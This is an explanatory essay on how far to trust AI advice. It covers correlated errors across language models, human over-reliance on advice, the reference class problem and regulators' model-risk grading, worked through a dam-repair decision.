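### Do language models share their mistakes?

Language models have made extra opinions easy to get, and Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have again started generating many versions of a program. Whether this helps depends on how much the models' errors overlap.

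*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of hundreds of models to multiple-choice questions. On a set of questions with four options, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On a set where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

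The overlap was greater for more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Kim and colleagues report that Goel and colleagues (2025) also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, using a measure that adjusts for accuracy. Some of this pattern could come from errors in the answer keys, because when a key is wrong, accurate models that agree on the right answer are counted as sharing a mistake. But part of it is probably real, because the errors that remain in more accurate models tend to be on questions with a tempting wrong answer, which other models are likely to choose too.

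A buyer can't rely on brand names to find models that make different mistakes. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions they both missed, although the researchers knew of no public statement linking the two models.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows that shared errors can make a majority vote less accurate than the best single model. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of questions, but the correct answer often lost the vote.

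### Both wrong, or wrong in the same way?

Two advisers can both be wrong and still disagree, which warns the user. If she acts only when they agree, the chance of an unnoticed error is:

P(adviser wrong) × P(checker wrong, given adviser wrong) × P(same answer, given both wrong)

If the first adviser is wrong in 1% of cases, the second is also wrong in 40% of those, and their wrong answers match 60% of the time, then both give the user the same wrong answer in 0.24% of cases. In another 0.16%, they are wrong in different ways and the user sees a disagreement. The percentages from Kim and colleagues measure only how often two models' answers match when both are wrong, so they don't show how often a second model errs when the first has.

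For a yes-or-no question, such as whether a painkiller is safe with a blood thinner, the last factor is 100% because two models that are both wrong must give the same answer. Different wrong answers can also lead to the same harm, as when one model tells an asthma patient to wait a day and another tells him to wait a week.

A disagreement between two advisers is useful only to someone who has a safe alternative. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system that ran two programs and turned the signals red if their results differed. The plant managers could similarly shut down the plant if two advisers disagreed.

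Researching the questions on which models disagree can also be safer than relying on a vote. In the Colombian test, all 15 models were wrong on only 1.6% of questions, so they can't have agreed on a wrong answer more often than that. If they had all agreed on half of the questions, at most 3.2% of those answers would have been wrong, compared with 9.5% of the best model's answers overall. A lawyer would then have to research the other half herself.

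### What makes a check more independent?

Asking the same model again is usually the weakest check, because it can reveal guesses but won't catch a mistake the model makes consistently. When ChatGPT Health missed the asthma or ketoacidosis emergency, another of its replies about the same condition would have missed it too about 76% of the time. Kim and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Wu and colleagues (not the Wu on the NOHARM team) in which changing the prompt or the randomness setting did not make the code one model wrote much more diverse.

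A second opinion is somewhat better if it comes from another company's model. In the larger set of models that Kim and colleagues studied, other things being equal, two models agreed on their errors about 7 percentage points more often if they came from the same company, and about 8 points more often if they had the same underlying design. Most of the overlap in errors remains even when both the company and the design differ.

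A check is more valuable when its weak points differ from the adviser's. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* extends Eckhardt and Lee's model to programs written by different methods and finds that this makes joint failures less likely. If the 2.5% of questions that are hard for the checker don't overlap with the 2.5% that are hard for the adviser, the two are never wrong together, which is even better than if their errors were independent. A pharmacist who looks up a drug pair in a database of reported bleeds uses different data from a model that answers from its training text. A program that calculates a dose from the patient's weight uses a different method.

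Direct observation can avoid the adviser's mistakes. Suppose the plant's adviser says that a high pressure reading comes from a faulty sensor. A second model that reads the same log depends on the same sensor, but an engineer can check the pressure on a separate mechanical gauge.

She can also look for a test that could prove the adviser wrong. If she isolates the sensor from the vessel and vents it, a working sensor should drop to zero, which would suggest that the pressure was real. If working sensors do this 95% of the time, the test misses only 5% of the cases in which the adviser wrongly blames the sensor, however persuasive its reasoning. Asking the adviser to explain again is a much worse test, because it will probably give a good explanation whether it is right or wrong.

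Different methods can fail together if they start from the same wrong information. All 27 programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment were based on one specification, so an error in it could have affected all of them. If a patient forgets to mention her failing kidneys, five models and a pharmacist may all give her the same bad advice. The checker should gather the important facts itself, and preferably reach its own answer before seeing the adviser's.

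### Do people catch wrong advice?

Often the person who asked for the advice is also the one who checks it. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) defines over-reliance as relying on a model beyond its warranted capabilities, either by accepting wrong output or by delegating a decision that one shouldn't. Over-reliance is a behavior, unlike trust, which is an attitude, so a doctor in a hurry can follow a system she distrusts. Professionals over-rely on models too. The paper mentions lawyers who submitted a court brief citing six cases that a model had invented.

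*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) describes two main ways researchers measure over-reliance. The traditional measure is how often people give a wrong answer after receiving wrong advice. A newer one, relative self-reliance, is how often people keep their answer when they were right before seeing the wrong advice.

Suppose a doctor receives wrong advice on 100 yes-or-no cases. Before seeing the advice, she was right on 60 and wrong on 40. She keeps her right answer in 45 of the 60 and stays wrong in the other 40. Her relative self-reliance is 45/60, or 75%, but her final answer is wrong in 55 of the 100 cases. Risk calculations should use the 55%. Relative self-reliance reflects only the 15 errors the advice caused, because she would have got the other 40 wrong anyway.

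A small experiment suggests that an AI adviser's bias can weaken people's ability to check its advice. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) asked 46 people to decide whether made-up patients had a cold, influenza or dengue fever, before and after seeing an AI system's advice. One version of the system was trained on data with too many dengue cases, which made participants worse at judging when to follow its advice. With a version trained on balanced data, their judgement improved over time. The system's bias and people's tendency to ignore a disease's rarity also reinforced each other. A checker becomes less useful over time if their errors grow more like the adviser's.

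Wrong AI advice can mislead medical staff too. Tajima (2026), in *Theoretical Exploration of Error Thresholds for Clinical AI Decision Support in Nursing*, cites an experiment by Kücking and colleagues in which 223 physicians and nurses assessed wounds for skin damage from moisture. Correct AI advice multiplied the odds of a correct decision by ten, but wrong advice made the staff significantly less accurate. People can also fail to use good advice, as the physicians in the NOHARM study did when they left out many of GPT-5.4's useful suggestions.

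Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments and found mixed results for ways to improve how people rely on AI advice. Getting a second opinion helped, as did making people think before they accepted an answer. Several kinds of explanation made no difference, and neither did showing the AI's uncertainty, so reporting a probability may not be enough. In 20 of the 22 studies, the participants were novices. Most of the experiments also asked people for their own decision before showing them the advice. Few people do that at home, so these experiments may understate how often people accept wrong advice.

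### When good advice stops people looking further

Advice can lead to worse decisions even if it is never wrong and the person who receives it is perfectly rational. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (Chen, Lin and Huang, 2026) shows this with a model of a doctor who can order tests before deciding whether to treat. Tests that remove more uncertainty cost her more.

In their example, 30% of patients have a mild condition and gain 1 from treatment, 10% have a severe condition and gain 3, and the other 60% have a condition that makes treatment harmful and lose 3. An AI adviser then tells the doctor, with perfect accuracy, which patients are severe. For 1,000 patients, the model gives:

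| Condition | Patients | Treated without AI | Treated with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 300 | 133 | 0 |
| Harmed by treatment | 600 | 9 | 0 |
| Severe | 100 | 86 | 100 |
| Total benefit of the decisions | | 364 | 300 |

Without AI, the doctor orders tests mainly because a patient might have a severe condition, and these tests also reveal many of the mild cases. Once the AI has ruled out a severe condition, she no longer finds further tests worth ordering. She then treats none of the patients the AI has cleared, including those with mild conditions, and the benefit of her decisions falls by 17.6%.

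The doctor herself is better off, because she avoids testing costs of 244. If those costs are real expenses, the advice is an improvement overall. If they are mostly her own time and trouble, the advice helps her but harms her patients. Chen and colleagues also show that when advice can do this kind of damage, making it more informative may make decisions worse before it makes them better.

They prove that this can't happen when there are only two possibilities, such as a painkiller being safe or unsafe. But the proof assumes that the user knows exactly how reliable the advice is. Someone who overestimates its reliability may stop checking too soon on any question. The model doesn't show how common the problem is, but it gives hospitals a reason to record whether staff order fewer follow-up tests after they start using an AI adviser, as Chen and colleagues recommend.

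### How accurate must advice be for a nurse?

Tajima combines an AI system's accuracy with people's tendency to follow it. If A is the AI's accuracy and R is the chance that a nurse follows its advice, the predicted error rate is:

R × (1 − A)

For a new nurse on a complex task, R = 0.671 + 0.301A in the model. To keep the error rate below 10%, A must be at least 0.894. At that accuracy, R is 0.94 and the error rate is 0.94 × 0.106, or just under 10%. If the nurse followed every recommendation, the AI would need an accuracy of 0.90, so her judgement lowers the required accuracy by less than one percentage point.

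The data behind R come from three experiments in which 3,502 members of the public, not nurses, used a computer's help to predict whether people at speed-dating events would want to meet again. Tajima based the effects of experience and task complexity on theory, and warns that the thresholds are "illustrative model outputs, not nursing-derived empirical standards".

The dating experiments also measured how often people agreed with the computer overall, whether it was right or wrong. Nurses may follow wrong advice less often than that overall rate. If the model assumes they follow wrong advice half as often, the accuracy needed to keep errors below 20% drops from 0.78 to 0.52.

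However, the basic model assumes that a nurse who ignores the AI is always right. If she is right only 60% of the time, the AI accuracy needed to meet the 10% error target rises to 91.7%. An experienced nurse on a simple task ignores the AI more often, so her own mistakes matter more. If she is right no more than 70% of the time on her own, even a perfect AI can't bring the error rate below 10%.

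A target of 10% is also far too high for catastrophic errors. If the limit is 0.1%, as it was for the woman on the blood thinner, the AI would have to be right about 99.9% of the time under the basic formula, because the formula assumes that a new nurse would follow about 97% of the AI's wrong advice.

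## How should one decide when no track record fits the case?

Every error rate describes a group of answers, such as answers about asthma or answers to questions on which two models disagree. Someone deciding whether to trust a single answer has to choose which group to compare it with, and that choice can change the decision.

Suppose an AI adviser recommends that the owners of an old dam put off a repair for a year, and puts the added chance of the dam failing at one in a million. The delay would save $2 million and a failure would cost $5 billion. If p is the chance of failure itself, the owners' error threshold is 2/(2 + 5,000), or about 0.04%, so the advice looks safe by a factor of 400. But the analysis behind it may be unsound. The owners' engineers have checked 4,000 of the adviser's earlier analyses:

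| Class | Checked | Unsound | Share unsound |
|---|---|---|---|
| All engineering analyses | 4,000 | 40 | 1% |
| Analyses of dams | 100 | 5 | 5% |
| Analyses that recommended putting off a repair | 40 | 6 | 15% |
| Analyses of dams that recommended putting off a repair | 2 | 0 | 0% |

The new analysis belongs to all four classes. Philosophers call the choice among them the reference class problem, which John Venn described in 1866. Hans Reichenbach later recommended using the narrowest class with reliable statistics. Here the narrowest class has two analyses, both sound, which rules out only error rates above 78%. The next two classes overlap, but neither contains the other, so we can't use Reichenbach's rule to choose between 5% and 15%.

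Hájek (2007) argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that people who treat probabilities as degrees of belief still face the reference class problem. They need a reason to believe 5% rather than 15%. In *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*, Devanesan (2023) makes a similar reply to a proposal that doctors treat an individual patient's probabilities as degrees of belief. Doctors would still have the difficult task of deciding which facts about the patient to base those probabilities on.

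A company that receives hundreds of such analyses can test the competing error rates, but the owners of a single dam have to decide before they could collect that evidence. Suppose one reference class implies that 1% of the company's next 200 analyses are unsound and another implies 15%. Engineers who check all 200 should find about 2 unsound analyses if the first figure is right and about 30 if the second is, so the result will refute at least one of them.

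### Averaging the classes

One response is to give each class a weight and take the average. If the owners put half the weight on all engineering analyses, 30% on dams and 20% on postponed repairs, the chance that the analysis is unsound is:

0.5 × 1% + 0.3 × 5% + 0.2 × 15% = 5%

This always gives an answer, and the average is enough to apply the expected-loss rule to a single decision. But nobody measured the weights. Weights of 70%, 20% and 10% give an average of 3.2%, and the owners' decision depends on whether the average is above or below 4%.

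The owners can add the two sound analyses in the narrowest class to their estimate. If they treat their 5% as equivalent to 20 earlier cases, one of them unsound, adding the two makes it one in 22, or about 4.5%. So a tiny class should move the estimate only slightly, even if it fits the case perfectly.

### Keeping a range

Owners who can't defend any set of weights might keep the whole range, from 1% to 15%. Philosophers and statisticians call this an imprecise probability, and it needs its own decision rule. A common one is to choose the option whose lowest expected value across that range is highest. Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed this rule in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-unique Prior* (1989).

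If an unsound analysis means a 1% chance of failure, delaying the repair gains about $1.5 million on average at the bottom of the range and loses about $5.5 million on average at the top. Repairing now is worth zero by definition, so it is the better choice under the cautious rule. This holds even if the owners think 15% is very unlikely. The rule uses only the worst figure in the range, so anyone who can add a more alarming class to the list can control the decision.

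Some cautious rules can also forbid every option. Suppose the repair is risky too, because crews must drill into a full dam, and engineers put the risk between 0.001% and 0.02%. The delay's risk is between 0.01% and 0.15%. A rule against any option whose risk might exceed 0.01% forbids both, but the owners have to choose one. Comparing the worst cases lets them choose, and still favours the repair.

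Comparing worst cases has a related problem when decisions come one at a time. In *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp* (2010), Adam Elga imagines two bets on the same event. The first loses $10 if the event happens and wins $15 if it doesn't, and the second does the reverse. Someone who thinks the event's probability could be anywhere from 10% to 80% and looks only at the worst case refuses each bet, although taking both would guarantee $5. Defenders of the worst-case rule reply that she should judge the two bets as a package. That works if she knows the second bet is coming, but a dam owner rarely knows what the next decision will be.

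### Scoring the experts

The third response is to ask experts and trust them according to how well they do on questions with known answers. Roger Cooke set out the best-known method in *Experts in Uncertainty* (1991). Each expert estimates quantities that the person running the exercise knows but the expert doesn't, such as how much water seeped through a certain dam in a certain year.

For each question, an expert gives three numbers: one that she thinks the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, one with a 50% chance and one with a 95% chance. They divide the possible answers into four intervals, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true answers. If s_i is the share that actually falls in interval i, p_i is the share that should, and there are N questions, her misfit is:

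2N × Σ s_i × ln(s_i/p_i)

Her calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would have a misfit at least this large by chance (statisticians calculate it from a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom). Narrower ranges give her a higher information score. Her weight is proportional to the product of the two scores. The method usually drops experts whose calibration score is below a cutoff.

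Three invented experts show how this works. Each answers 20 test questions and then estimates how many analyses like the one about the dam are unsound:

| Expert | True answers outside her 90% range | Calibration | Information | Weight | Her estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1.0 | 1 | 83% | 6% |
| B | 6 | 0.10 | 2 | 17% | 2% |
| C | 10 | 0.0001 | 3 | 0% | 0.1% |

Expert C gives the narrowest ranges and would probably sound the most authoritative in a meeting, but half of the true answers fell outside those ranges. The weighted estimate is 5.3%, whereas a simple average of the three estimates would be 2.7%. The owners would repair the dam if they used the first figure and postpone the repair if they used the second.

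In *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (2017), Abigail Colson and Cooke tested the method on 33 professional studies by setting the weights with some of the test questions and scoring the result on the rest. Performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies on a combined score for calibration and information. They scored higher because their ranges were narrower, but their calibration on the new questions was slightly worse, which is a drawback for someone who mainly fears being badly surprised.

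Twenty questions are also too few to show whether an expert can judge one-in-10,000 risks well. Whoever picks the questions also picks a reference class, since skill at predicting seepage may not carry over to spotting flawed analyses. One could score AI models the same way, provided the answers weren't in their training data.

### The dam

The weighted average and the scored experts both gave about 5%, so let that be the chance that the analysis is unsound. If it is, the owners fall back on what they believed before reading it, which was that a dam with this kind of damage has about a 1% chance of failing if nobody repairs it for a year. The formula for argument failure gives an added risk of:

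0.95 × 1/1,000,000 + 0.05 × 1% ≈ 0.05%

This is above the 0.04% threshold, so the repair should go ahead. The delay saves $2 million but has an expected loss of $2.5 million, nearly all of which comes from the chance that the analysis is unsound.

Before deciding, they could pay for an independent review. Suppose reviewers catch 80% of unsound analyses, never reject a sound one, and pass this one. The chance that it is unsound falls to:

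(0.05 × 0.2)/(0.05 × 0.2 + 0.95) ≈ 1.04%

The added risk is then about 0.0105%, and the expected loss from delaying is about $0.53 million. By the expected-loss rule, the owners should now put off the repair. But if they also have a fixed limit of 0.01% on the chance of destroying the town below the dam, the added risk from delaying exceeds that limit by a twentieth.

The table gives the break-even value of each doubtful input, with the others held fixed:

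| Input | Assumed | No review: delay pays if | Review passed: delay pays if | Review passed: delay is within the limit if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the analysis is unsound (before any review) | 5% | below 4.0% | below 17% | below 4.8% |
| Chance of failure if it is unsound | 1% | below 0.80% | below 3.8% | below 0.95% |
| Share of unsound analyses that reviewers catch | 80% | | above 21% | above 81% |

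After the review, the expected-loss rule favors the delay for a wide range of inputs, even if the reviewers miss three unsound analyses in four. But whether the delay meets the fixed limit depends on whether they catch 80% or 81% of the unsound analyses. If they also rejected one sound analysis in ten, they would have to catch 83%. Measuring the share they catch to within one percentage point would take about 6,000 analyses with known flaws, which no dam owner has.

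The decision also depends on the cost of a failure. Without a review, the delay would be worthwhile if a failure cost less than about $4 billion, rather than $5 billion. An estimate for a flooded town could easily be wrong by that much, especially because someone has to decide how to count deaths as a cost.

The limit also makes the value of the review change implausibly with a small difference in how much it catches. By the expected-loss rule, the owners should pay up to $1.4 million for the review, since they would otherwise repair the dam now and save nothing. If they must obey the limit, a review that catches 80% is worth nothing, because they will repair the dam whatever the result, but one that catches 82% is worth about $1.5 million.

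Still, the owners shouldn't approve the delay just because the risk is only slightly above the limit. If they allow every small breach, they have in effect raised the limit. They could instead look for a second check that works differently from the first. If it caught half of the unsound analyses that the reviewers had missed, and this analysis passed, the risk would fall to about 0.005%, low enough that moderate errors in the inputs wouldn't push it over the limit.

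### How institutions grade these decisions

Regulators have mostly avoided putting numbers on such inputs. In January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published a draft framework, *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making*, for companies that use AI to produce evidence about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. In its seven steps, a company defines the question, defines exactly how it will use the model, assesses the risk, plans how to show that the model is credible, carries out the plan, documents the results and decides whether the model is good enough for that use.

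The third step combines two grades into a rating of model risk. Model influence is how much the decision rests on the AI model compared with other evidence. Decision consequence is how bad the outcome of a wrong decision could be and how likely that outcome is. The FDA gives two hypothetical examples. In the first, a drug can cause a life-threatening reaction, and a model alone decides which trial participants can go home after a dose instead of staying in hospital for 24 hours. Both grades are high, so the model risk is high. In the second, a model checks whether vials of an injected drug contain the right volume. The consequence is again high, but the manufacturer also measures a sample from every batch, so the model's influence is low and the model risk is medium.

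For a riskier use, the FDA expects stricter performance criteria and more detailed documentation, but the risk grades don't determine an acceptable error rate. The grades also depend on how good the other evidence is. For example, if 1% of the vials in a batch are underfilled, checking a sample of 20 is weak evidence because the sample has only an 18% chance of including one. The dam would get the highest grade on both scales before the review, and perhaps a medium risk overall afterwards, but the owners can't use the grades to decide whether catching 80% is enough.

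The FDA framework was still listed as a draft on the government's website in late July 2026. Drug Discovery News noted that more than a year had passed since the comment period closed in April 2025. Even a final version wouldn't be binding. The agency's commissioner and chief AI officer had both left by that summer, and Bilodeau (2026), in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*, reports uncertainty about how fast the agency's AI plans will move.

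The FDA has nevertheless used the same two questions elsewhere. According to Mintz's *FDA In Flux* (2026), an FDA discussion paper from August 2026 grades medical devices with generative AI by how independently they act and by the consequences of relying on a wrong output. The discussion paper also discusses testing these devices somewhat like medical boards test doctors, and accepting more uncertainty before approval in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards.

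The FDA already insists on human review of AI recommendations in drug manufacturing. Its acting head of drug regulation said in 2026 that an expert in the company's quality unit must clear any such recommendation before anyone acts on it. The National Law Review's *FDA Warns Against “Over-Reliance” on AI Pharmaceutical Manufacturing* (2026) raises the question of how much review is enough, and notes that staff who may be held responsible have little reason to review less, however reliable the tool is. The dam example suggests one answer, which is to decide what share of errors the review must catch for a given purpose, since a fifth may be enough for some purposes but not for one that needs four fifths.

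American bank supervisors have dealt with this problem for longer, because banks have relied on statistical models for decades. In April 2026 they replaced their 2011 guidance with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other agencies. It grades a model by its inherent risk and its materiality. Inherent risk rises with the model's complexity and the number of assumptions. Materiality combines how much of the bank's business depends on the output with what the bank uses it for. A model with little materiality may need only monitoring, while an important one needs rigorous checks.

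The supervisors also recommend "effective challenge", meaning criticism by experts who are skilled enough to find flaws, independent enough to be objective and influential enough in the bank to get changes made. A reviewer who finds the flaw in the dam analysis but can't stop the delay hasn't reduced the risk. Banks should also consider their models' risks together, since several may share the same data or assumptions.

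This guidance doesn't cover generative AI or AI agents, which the supervisors consider too new and fast-changing. A bank that asks a chatbot whether a loan portfolio is safe has to work out its own controls. The supervisors don't enforce the guidance, although they can still act against unsafe practices or violations of law. They planned to ask the public for information about AI models, including generative ones, according to the consultancy KPMG.

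Grades like these are useful when nobody can estimate a probability, because they at least direct the most scrutiny to decisions that rest on AI alone and could do serious harm. But one grade covers very different risks. A "high" consequence could be a loss of $50 million or $5 billion, and the error thresholds for those differ by a factor of about 100.

### Setting the threshold before seeing the advice

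The dam owners want the $2 million, and the adviser's report may be long, clear and persuasive. If reading it lowers their estimate of the probability that the analysis is unsound from 5% to 3.9%, their decision reverses. Nobody, including the owners, would notice such a small change. Fluent writing by a language model is also poor evidence that its analysis is sound.

The owners can guard against this by writing down their threshold, reference classes and weights before they open the report. They should also record what they will believe about the dam if the analysis turns out to be worthless. Any later change to what they wrote down should need approval from a colleague with no stake in the savings. A good test of a proposed change is whether the owners would have accepted equally strong evidence pointing the other way.

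The drawback is that they may learn something important too late to use it. If a contractor's new quote shows that the delay would save $20 million, the threshold should be 0.4%, and owners who had bound themselves to 0.04% would turn down an option worth about $17.5 million on average. So it is better to fix the formula and the doubtful probabilities in advance and leave the savings and the repair bill open. A fixed limit on the chance of destroying the town shouldn't change with the quote.

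Committing in advance also takes time, which people making a decision about a dam have but an engineer responding to an alarm does not. A plant can prepare for alarms by setting thresholds for classes of decisions during a quiet week. But an unusual alarm may fit several of these classes or none, which brings back the reference class problem.

### Reversible and staged actions

There are often options between taking the advice and refusing it. The owners could put off the repair but lower the reservoir for the year. Say this costs $0.6 million in lost electricity and cuts the chance of failure, if the analysis is unsound, from 1% to 0.1%. Even without a review, the added risk is then about 0.005%, which satisfies both the threshold and the limit. After subtracting the lost electricity and an expected loss of about $0.25 million, the owners are still about $1.1 million better off than if they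 repaired the dam now.

The 0.1% is also a guess, but the true figure could be nearly twice as high before the plan exceeded the limit. The review left a much smaller margin. The plan works because it reduces the harm from bad advice, so the owners don't need to know as precisely how likely the advice is to be bad.

They could also delay in stages of three months and begin the repair if the gauges show more water seeping through. This helps only if a failing dam gives a warning and the crews have time to act on it. The gauges won't give useful warning of an earthquake. Three months without a failure is also weak evidence that the analysis was sound. The dam had a 99.75% chance of surviving that long even if the analysis was unsound, so the chance that the analysis is unsound falls only from 5% to 4.99%.

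Splitting a bad plan into stages can make it look acceptable. Each three-month delay adds about 0.0125% to the risk, so owners who compare every stage with the 0.04% threshold for the whole year will approve all four and end up with a total risk of 0.05%. But each stage saves only $0.5 million, so its threshold is 0.01%. The added risk exceeds that, so the owners should refuse the first stage, just as they should refuse the whole year, unless the monitoring actually lowers the risk.

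Caution of this kind has a drawback even when it works. A hospital that first tries an adviser's new dosing rule on one ward will protect most of its patients if the rule is dangerous, but if the rule is good, patients on the other wards go without it for months. The owners can refill a reservoir, but some decisions have no smaller version, such as whether to evacuate a town that has an hour before the flood.
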